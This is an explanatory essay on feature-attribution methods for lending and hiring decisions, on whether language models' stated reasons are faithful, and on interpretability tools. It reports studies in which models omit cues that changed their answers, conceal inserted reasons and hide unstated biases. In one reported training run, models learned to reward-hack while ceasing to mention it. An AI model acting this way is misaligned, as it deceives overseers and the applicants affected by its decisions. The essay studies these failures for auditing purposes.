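Some methods fail the most basic test, whether their scores depend on the trained model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and ran each method again. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that shows what a network has learned should change completely in both cases. Maps made from plain gradients did change,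 but a popular method called guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for the randomised network. Its maps mostly traced the edges of objects, and people found them convincing because they expected the network to use those edges.

Passing this test shows only that a score depends on the model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tabular, text and image data. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. They also interviewed data scientists who use these methods. Many had no principled way to resolve a disagreement and relied on habits such as trusting the method they knew best.

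*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that choosing a better-known method would not remove the difficulty. It proves that certain methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses their scores to infer how a model behaves. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The method is complete, which here means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output.
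- The method is linear, so that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to take many shapes near the applicant, as neural networks easily are.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. LIME's scores don't have to add up this way, so the theorem does not cover LIME.

The failure can occur in a model whose only feature is income. An applicant with an income of 40,000 scores 50, and the baseline applicant, with an income of 60,000, scores 70. Any complete method must attribute the whole difference, −20, to income. One model might add a point for every extra thousand of income, so that someone earning 45,000 scores 55. In another, the score might fall to 45 at an income of 45,000 and then climb steeply to 70 at 60,000. Income gets −20 in both models, so an applicant cannot tell from the attribution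 whether earning slightly more would raise their score, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

The statement "income lowered your score by 20 points compared with our baseline" is true of both models, so a notice based on SHAP can be true despite the theorem. But many applicants will also conclude that a particular change would have helped, and the theorem undermines that conclusion.

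In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the sign does show which way to move. For very small changes, a developer can use the model's slope at the applicant's position. Anyone with access to the model can also run it with an income of 45 and see the result. Lenders can also restrict the model. FinRegLab describes banks that require the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. This rule would exclude the second model above, but it can reduce accuracy if the true relationship is not one-directional.

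### Which test of faithfulness should a lender use?

If methods disagree, the obvious solution is to measure which explanation is most faithful. But the measures disagree too, as Shanklin and colleagues show. They examine three:

- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls after someone removes the named features. A larger fall is better.
- Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost when only the named features remain. A smaller loss is better.
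- Infidelity measures how far the changes that the attributions predict differ from the changes that occur. A smaller difference is better.

They prove that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. An extended version of their credit example shows how. A short credit history and heavy credit use again add 4 points of risk, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, for a total of 9.5.

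One notice might name only the short history, and another only the missed payments. Removing the short history lowers the risk by 4, while removing the missed payments lowers it by 3, so the first notice does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the short history lowers the risk by 9.5, to 0, while keeping only the missed payments lowers it by 6.5, to 3, so the second notice does better on sufficiency.

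Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 points each to the short history and heavy credit use. A notice limited to two reasons would therefore name missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit-use figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

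Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that Shapley values are wrong here. Dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, and the alternative of ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would give no credit to either of two factors when each is enough to trigger a penalty. Each measure tests a different claim, and they think the choice between them has to depend on the purpose of the explanation. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't settle the matter, and a lender also has to report which measure it used and why that measure suits a refusal notice.

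A firm acting in bad faith can make attribution scores mislead, so a regulator should not accept them on the firm's word alone.

### Tests on credit models

None of these results measures how often the tools fail on the models lenders use. Blattner and colleagues tested this with US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They trained two simple models and two complex ones, which used hundreds of features. They selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whom one of the complex models would have refused because it predicted more than a 10% chance of default. Five technology companies and the researchers used LIME or SHAP tools to name four drivers of each refusal.

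One test used other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of the matching applicants too. The complex models would have accepted 33% of applicants matched on four random features, 28% of those matched on LIME's features, and 4% of those matched on features from the best group of SHAP tools.

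The SHAP tools in that group named the features that had raised the predicted risk most. Two others ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant. With those two, the model accepted 15% to 24% of the matching applicants. So a lender could use a good method and still lose much of the method's accuracy by ignoring whether each score was positive or negative.

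However, the matching test can pass a tool that names the wrong feature. If verified income is a copy of stated income, applicants who match on one also match on the other. A tool that named verified income would then pass, even if the model relied only on stated income.

A further test changed the named features in the applicant's favour and left the rest alone. On the complex models, changing the features named by the best SHAP tools lowered the predicted chance of default by about 4 percentage points on average. Changing random features made almost no difference, and changing the features LIME named raised the prediction by 1 point. The researchers also tested changing the feature most closely correlated with each named one. This had less effect on both complex models than changing the features the best SHAP tools named, which is good evidence that those tools had found features the models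 relied on and not just features correlated with them.

LIME did better on a logistic regression, a simpler model close to the linear form LIME assumes. Its features lowered the predicted risk by 12 points there, compared with 7 for the best SHAP group. LIME's weaker results on the complex models are therefore not a reason to reject it for all models.

Even the successful tools often named different features. On the complex models, two tools from the best SHAP group agreed on only 1.8 of the four features on average. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to overlapping features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When they sorted the features into 14 broader categories, agreement rose to about 2.3. Two lenders with the same model could still send noticeably different notices.

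The tests also show that four reasons can convey little about a model with hundreds of features. If the refused applicants had made the changes suggested by the best SHAP tools, the model would have approved only 13% of them. It would still have refused most of them because the rest of their record also counted against them.

Blattner and colleagues note that they had no list of true reasons to compare the tools with, so they could show only that some tools did better than others and better than random or correlated features. The credit bureau also required them to hide the names of some features, so they couldn't test how a lender turns features into the wording on a notice.

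### How banks turn scores into reasons

FinRegLab describes how banks carry out that later step. The lender computes a Shapley value for each feature, adds up the values of related features, and lists the four or five groups with the largest totals. In one example, the four largest values (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) all concern late card payments, so a notice with four reasons would list only late payments if the lender didn't group them. Grouping combines them into one reason with a total of 0.7, so the notice can also list credit use (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

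Shapley values for the features in a group can validly be added together, which isn't true of every method's scores. But people have to judge which features belong together. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone is not enough to justify a group, and that careless grouping can hide what the model is doing. A lender that grouped postcode and income as "financial circumstances" would give a misleading reason even though its arithmetic was correct.

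In one early shortcut, a lender trained a simple model to predict the complex model's outputs and then explained the simple model. The framework rejects this method because it doesn't measure the importance of features in the complex model accurately enough for notices. LIME also relies on a simple model, but it fits a new one for each applicant.

Under the framework, a lender can check a stated reason by replacing all the features in that group with the values of a randomly chosen strong applicant and running the model again. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with several strong applicants and averages the results. It can then do the same for reasons that were not on the notice, to see whether replacing their features would have improved the score more.

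That last comparison would catch the problem in the missed-payments example. Replacing the short history lowers the risk by 4 points, while replacing the missed payments lowers it by 3, so the lender would learn that its notice had left out an important factor. The comparison would not help where either of two factors was enough to trigger the penalty, unless the lender replaced both at once. It also would not show which income figure mattered if both were in the same group, because they would change together. To answer the applicant who mistyped a figure, the lender would have to change stated income by itself.

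FinRegLab acknowledges that the check doesn't reveal the true reasons with certainty, since risk may be spread over several related features. The framework also reports what banks do and recommend, without any new measurements of how often their notices are right. The check's strength is that it compares the stated reasons with the model's own outputs, rather than relying on the reputation of the method that produced those reasons.

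The wording of a stated reason can be wrong even when the attribution method correctly identifies the main feature behind a decision. For example, a model may treat both very low and very high credit use as risky. The reason "credit use too high" would then be false for an applicant whose use was very low.

### Turning scores into sentences

Most applicants can't interpret a list of SHAP values, so some firms and researchers have a large language model write the explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on this task, using data on loans, promotions, school performance and law-school admissions. From each dataset, they selected 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. For each person, the language models received the person's details, typical values for people with a favourable prediction,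 and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The instructions explained what the SHAP values meant.

The researchers then checked whether each explanation was right about whether a feature had helped or harmed the person. Another language model extracted the claims, and its extractions were fully correct for 94 of the 100 explanations checked by hand.

| Language model | Directions stated correctly |
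|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 71% |
| ministral-14b | 76% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 90% |
| gpt-4.1 | 94% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99% |

In 86% of the errors, the explanation attributed the bad outcome to a feature that had helped the person. For example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the promotion data. In 37 of 39 cases, gpt-4o-mini wrote that it had counted against them, apparently because more experience sounds better. More women than men had this amount of experience. As a result, gpt-4o-mini correctly told 37% of women and 70% of men whether the most important feature had helped or hurt them.

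Some errors arose because the researchers selected the three features with the largest SHAP values, whether those features counted for or against the student. This was the approach that did worse in the credit tests. For a third of the students, all three features counted in their favor, so the instructions contained no main reason for the bad prediction. Two of the language models then invented one, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. A firm could reduce such errors by supplying only the features that counted against the person.

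A firm can check this step more easily than any earlier one, because it has the SHAP values and can compare every direction stated in the letter with them before sending it. But that comparison shows only that the letter matches the scores. If the scores are wrong about the model, a letter that matches them will be wrong too.

The most accurate of the five language models, claude-sonnet-4-6, had a different fault. The instructions stated that the prediction model had not used gender or race. In the law-school explanations, claude-sonnet-4-6 told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that these traits "played no role in this decision". Neither trait was an input, but nothing in the instructions or the SHAP values ruled out proxies for them among the remaining columns.

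## When a language model explains its decision, is that the real reason?

A firm that has SHAP values can check a language model's letter against them. Many hiring and lending tools allow no such check, because the language model makes the decision itself. An employer supplies a CV and a job description, and the model writes a verdict and a reason, such as "Reject: no experience of managing a team".

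A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one. The model produces its stated reason the same way it produces its verdict. Training on human writing makes it likely to follow a rejection with the kind of reason people usually give, and later training favours answers that graders like. Neither stage normally compares the reason with the calculation behind the verdict. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this training rewards explanations for being plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

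A reason written after the verdict can't have caused it. Reasoning the model writes before its verdict, called the chain of thought, can affect the verdict, because the model computes the verdict from both that reasoning and the CV. But because the model also uses the CV directly, a name or an address can affect the verdict without appearing in the reasoning. It can also affect what reasoning the model writes.

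### Adding a cue and looking for it in the text

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they plant one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Suppose a cue changes 30 answers out of 100 in this way, and the model's explanations mention the cue in 12 of those 30. The model's faithfulness rate is then 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, because they give no evidence that the cue mattered.

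Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Their cues included an answer suggested by a supposed expert, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Such cues shifted models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks but were not mentioned in the written reasoning.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square beside the right answer in several easy examples, and then beside a possibly wrong answer in the real question. When the square changed a model's answer, the best ordinary model mentioned the square 3% of the time, while three reasoning models mentioned it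 17%, 25% and 35% of the time.

Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

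Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. How often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A firm therefore can't assume that a test of one language model holds for another, or that a larger model will give more faithful explanations.

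How often models mentioned a hint also depended on its kind. They mentioned hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that appealed to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Explanations may therefore seldom mention the cues that help a model reach its answer. This is a problem for lenders' notices, because a lender's model may rely most on the cues that usually work.

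Applicants normally see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In Young's data, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats this gap as a sign that models filter out information between the reasoning and the answer. Part of the gap may be due to length, because a short answer has less room to mention the hint. Either way, a firm that copies only the final answer into its letter leaves out most of the mentions.

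These percentages also depend on who or what judges whether a text "mentions" a hint. Three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 answers, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than such precise percentages make it seem, but models omit hints whichever method is used.

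More recent work examines subtler influences than planted answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on where and how a prompt conveys a preference. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a model's own values can shape its answers without being mentioned.

### Asking for the reason afterwards

An employer may keep only a model's decision and ask the model for a reason when a candidate complains. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested a similar situation by writing a reason into the model's chain of thought. They asked three models for various lists. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted an instruction to leave Einstein out, let the model finish its answer,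 and asked it why he was missing.

Some of the inserted reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Others were plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience and propaganda. Across 50 lists, each generated 100 times per model and type of reason, the results were:

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Later explanation gave the extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Later explanation gave the plausible reason |
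|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The inserted text therefore changed most answers, which is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect what follows. But the later explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as including a diversity of fields. A model may likewise describe the addition method taught in school after computing a sum internally in a different way.

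The low rates may partly reflect how Hao and colleagues counted. They report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with an inserted reason, and these seem to include answers that kept the item. A model asked why Einstein is missing from a list that includes him is unlikely to give the inserted reason. If DeepSeek-R1 gave the plausible reason only where the item was missing, its rate for those answers would be 35/56, or about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons to only about 7%.

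Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, and report that activation patterns linked to deception were strong during these explanations. The employer has the same problem whether or not that description is right. A reason the model writes after a complaint is a new output, and it may not match even the reasoning the model wrote when it made the decision.

### Unstated factors in decisions about people

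*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed details that might affect a decision. Software then wrote two versions of many applications, one that made the detail prominent and one that removed or reversed it, and recorded the decision on each.

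The researchers looked for details that changed decisions more often in one direction than the other, since random variation should change them equally often in both. They called such a detail an unverbalised bias if the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

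The hiring tests found an unstated preference for women in five of the seven models. In the loan tests, three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. Most of the effects were between 2 and 5 points. The direction of the demographic effects is less certain than their existence, because changing a name can also change other associations, such as the occupations it suggests.

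An effect of 3.7 points means about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. For most applicants, the sentence about religion made no difference, and a letter citing their debts may have been accurate. The lender can't tell from the letters which applicants' decisions the sentence changed, since the reasoning about debt was fluent whether it changed the decision or not.

Models often discussed the details that affected their decisions, including how close a candidate lived and whether they had international experience. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open model, mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses before any alteration, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, and Grok sometimes described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did change the decision, that statement would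 be false and would leave an applicant worse off than no mention at all, yet a tally of unstated factors would leave it out.

To check their method, the researchers told a model to favour certain details, either openly or in secret. The method found 85% of the secret preferences and correctly excluded all the open ones. But it can test only details that someone or something has proposed, so finding no secret preferences doesn't show that the written reasons are complete.

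### Models that score against a rubric

Firms also use language models as judges. They write a rubric, such as "score relevant experience from 1 to 5", and the model gives each CV or essay a score and a short rationale. The rubric states the criterion more clearly than most disclosures do, but it is an instruction to the model and doesn't describe what the model relies on.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe work by Lai and colleagues (2026), who start with known biases of model judges, including length, position and authority. They use a second model to insert these cues into the answers under review, see where the judge goes wrong, and then look for related biases. An employer could test CV scoring in much the same way, by making changes that should not affect a score for relevant experience, such as padding a CV without adding any experience, swapping the order of two candidates, or attributing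 the same reference letter to a more famous person.

The effect of order is the easiest to test because the texts stay the same. Suppose an employer has a model compare many pairs of candidates, each in both orders, and the candidate listed first wins 60% of the comparisons. If order never mattered, the first candidate would win exactly 50%, because each pair would produce one win for each position. A figure of 60% means that the winner changes with the order in at least 20% of the pairs. For those pairs, the stated reason will be one candidate's experience in one run and the other's in the next, and a person who reads only one run will see nothing wrong.

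Lai and colleagues compare error rates, which show that a cue changes the score but don't show whether the rationale mentions it. Most evidence on rationales comes from studies of decisions, such as the loan tests in which a formal tone helped applicants but the reasoning didn't mention it. Judges that use the same models probably don't give much more complete rationales, but a vendor should measure this for its own rubric.

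Researchers also rely on language models as judges. Arcuschin and colleagues used one to classify whether a text cited a detail as a reason or merely repeated it. Its classifications matched those of human annotators 84% of the time. Although it was instructed to look for reasons, the mere presence of a word sometimes changed its verdict. In the test with planted preferences, it missed six secret ones because legitimate financial reasoning contained related words.

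### Training can remove the mention and leave the shortcut

A developer who reads about a shortcut in a model's reasoning may want to penalise it. But the penalty could teach the model to stop mentioning the shortcut rather than stop taking it. Suppose a solution that passes a test earns 1 point, and reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses half a point. A model that takes the shortcut and mentions it earns 0.5. It earns 1 if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it, the same as if it had solved the problem properly. If the shortcut is easier than the proper solution, training will tend to produce models that take it without mentioning it.

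Google observed this effect when a penalty for shortcuts applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the training run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Over the run, words about reward hacking (earning a high grade without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

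Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and did not mention 11 of them. If actual shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the model would have taken 126 at the end and not mentioned 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

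The same distinction matters for the penalty that Soubki and colleagues suggest, in which the model trains on r − λs. The penalty can work if s measures the shortcut itself, but not if s measures only mentions of it. A hiring vendor could easily make this mistake by using a grader that marks down every rationale that mentions a candidate's age. The model may then learn to leave age out of the rationale while still using it in the score, removing evidence that an auditor needs.

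Training can have this result even without a penalty on the text. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where hints earned rewards, models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The effect isn't universal. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unverbalised biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model that had not had this kind of training. Models that have learned to seek reward would be a further concern, because a grader can also score their rationales.

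Some newer models may write down less of their reasoning. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) reported that safety researchers had raised this concern about OpenAI's Astra, which seemed able to solve hard math competition problems without visible working. In 2025, about forty researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked developers to test and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. If a model can decide without writing out its reasoning, an employer that saves the chain of thought may have little record of how the model reached a verdict.

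### Explanations that help people predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue for trusting models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They say planted cues become less useful for testing explanations as models improve, because better models fall for fewer of them. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

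In their test, a model receives a description of a patient, for example, and predicts whether the patient has heart disease. It also writes an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the answer, and has to guess what the first model will answer for another patient who differs in one or two features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate

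NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. A value of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped the predictor, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes. The results were similar when the predictor read the chain of thought instead.

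Any sensible explanation might help in this way, so the researchers also swapped in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But in the GPT-5 family, explanations from models with no access to the model being explained still provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

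The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it made all five predictors guess wrongly. The rate of such explanations was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for larger ones, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

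That example involves sex, but explanations were not generally most misleading when protected traits differed. The researchers measured relative risk, which is the rate of misleading explanations when a feature differs between two cases, divided by the rate when it doesn't. In predictions of people's income, the relative risk was about 1 for race, sex and age, so explanations misled about equally often whether or not those traits differed. It was about 1.3 for occupation and 1.4 to 1.6 for education, which means explanations misled 40% to 60% more often when education differed. In predictions of breast cancer recurrence, the relative risk was 1.83 for radiation therapy but about 1 for the degree of malignancy, although malignancy affected the predictions most.

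Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models poorly describe how they use complicated, relevant features, not that they hide social bias. The figures support this for the tasks tested, but a relative risk of 1 for race doesn't show that a model doesn't use race. If race changes few answers, explanations that omit it will rarely mislead a predictor.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave models known reasons in another way. They invented 100 characters, each with a kind of choice to make and random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the options. For example, one character chose between flats and might value low ceilings and dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute,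 and compared the answers with the weights inferred from the models' new choices.

The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 means perfect agreement in pattern and 0 means none. The same models without this training scored close to 0, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on characters outside those examples. It also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had deliberately given them.

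These are real successes, but refusal notices need more accuracy. If the reported and actual weights both followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about a third of the reports had the wrong sign, so the model would report that a feature counted in favour of an option when it counted against it, or the reverse. At 0.75, the share would be a little under a quarter. These are rough estimates, because the actual weights didn't follow this pattern exactly. The improvement also required correct weights to train on, so a lender using this method would first have to find out by other means what its model relies on.

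### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The favourable and unfavourable results can both be true of the same model. Suppose a loan model relies heavily on debt and slightly on religion, but its explanations cite only debt. Changing the applicant's religion changes the decision in 4 cases out of 100. Someone who trusts the explanations will expect no change, and will be right in the other 96. A cue test considers only the 4 changed decisions, and in all of them the explanation omits the cause. Mayne and colleagues measure how much people can learn from an explanation about a model's usual behaviour, while a cue test measures whether the explanation mentions a particular influence when it changed the decision.

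The studies also tested different kinds of influence. The favourable studies mostly used ordinary features of a decision, such as cholesterol or ceiling height, which models had no obvious incentive to misreport. Many of the planted cues were things a well-behaved model should not use. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 71% of the time and the extreme one only 18% of the time, which suggests that models are more likely to omit unwelcome reasons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 rarely mentioned helpful hints in logic puzzles, and education misled Mayne and colleagues' predictors more than race did.

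For a lender or an employer, the favourable results are most relevant to ordinary factors such as income and experience. The unfavourable results are most relevant to religion, dialect or an instruction planted in a CV, and leaving these out of an explanation would do the most harm.

### Could the model's text serve as the principal reasons?

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and writes "debt too high relative to income". That reason is specific enough for a notice under Regulation B, but it also has to describe a factor the model "actually considered or scored". The model's statement is some evidence that it does, but isn't enough alone. As Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, NSG is an average over many cases, and each applicant is entitled to accurate reasons for the decision in their own case. A lender that copies the model's reason without checking may be right, but it is in much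 the same position as the deployer that guesses "length of employment".

The lender can check by running the model again on the same application with a lower debt. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the lender should run each version several times. If the model refuses the original application 20 times out of 20 and the version with lower debt 3 times out of 20, the lender has good evidence that debt was a reason for the refusal.

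The lender still has to look for reasons that the model's explanation left out. Suppose the lender restores the original debt, changes only the sentence about religion, and refusals fall to 8 out of 20. Religion was then also a principal reason. A notice that cited only debt would be incomplete, and a fuller notice would disclose discrimination that the lender has to stop.

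## Can looking inside the model settle what it uses?

A lender can test whether religion affects a model's decision by changing the religion listed for an applicant, but only if it thinks of doing so. A developer with access to the model's weights can also study its internal activations, and may find a criterion that nobody thought to test. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. Since 2024 it has had successes, nearly all of them in showing that a model does use a particular feature.

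### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is the simplest tool. It can show that the activations contain information about a property such as the applicant's sex, but not that the output depends on that information, as the coloured shapes example illustrated.

Activation patching tests that dependence. Suppose two loan applications differ only in postcode, and the model scores the first 58 and the second 42. The developer runs the first application again, but replaces the activations of one component with those from the second. If m is the score and a is the replaced activations, the effect is

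effect = m(first application, with a taken from the second) − m(first application).

If the score falls to 50, the effect is 50 − 58 = −8, so replacing this one component reproduces half of the difference between the postcodes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Patching every component separately would take too long in a large model, so they estimate the effects from how sensitive the output is to each activation, much as integrated gradients does for input features.

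Ablation removes an activation instead of swapping it, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If the output changes, it depended on that activation. However, the model may never normally produce a zero there, and zeroing may then break it for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) zeroed the parts of several models' activations linked to race and sex, and the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

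Patching and ablation show that certain numbers matter, but not what they mean. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by rewriting the activations as a sum:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε.

Here x is the list of activations and b is a fixed offset. Each v is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction in the current text. The remainder, ε, is the part of x that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training penalises a large remainder and, like the lasso, the absolute size of the f's, so most of them are zero for any given text. Researchers call the directions features, but here they are called "internal features" to distinguish them from features of the applicant. A person or a language model names an internal feature by reading the texts where it is strongest. One that is strongest on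 "she", "her" and "actress" might get the label "female".

Circuit tracing follows internal features from the input to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million internal features, and graphed which ones influenced which others on a single prompt. They then suppressed some of these features in the original model to check the graph.

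In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised association as well as the two-step route.

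| Method | What the developer does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | predicts a property from the activations | the property can be read from the model |
| Patching | swaps in activations from another case | those activations affect the output in this case |
| Ablation of an internal feature | removes a named direction | the output depends on that direction, which seems to represent the property |
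| Circuit tracing | follows internal features through one output, then suppresses some | the property probably influenced this output by this route |

### Finding a shortcut without a test case

Marks and colleagues used internal features to remove a shortcut that testing on the available data could not have revealed. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so, as with the lender's two income figures, there was no way to tell from the data whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

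The researchers found 67 internal features that contributed to the classifier's answers. A person read examples for each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. The researchers removed those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, the answers of a classifier that didn't use gender would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

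| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. A developer who saw these results could truthfully say so, and could add that the edit had removed most of the effect. It would still be too strong to say that the edited classifier ignores gender, because its answers matched gender slightly more often than chance.

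The person reading the features had an advantage because gendered words are easy to recognise, whereas a mark left by one hospital's scanner might mean nothing to them. The result also comes from one task and a very small model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations in data, but that simpler methods gave similar results.

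### When the model's account of its steps is wrong

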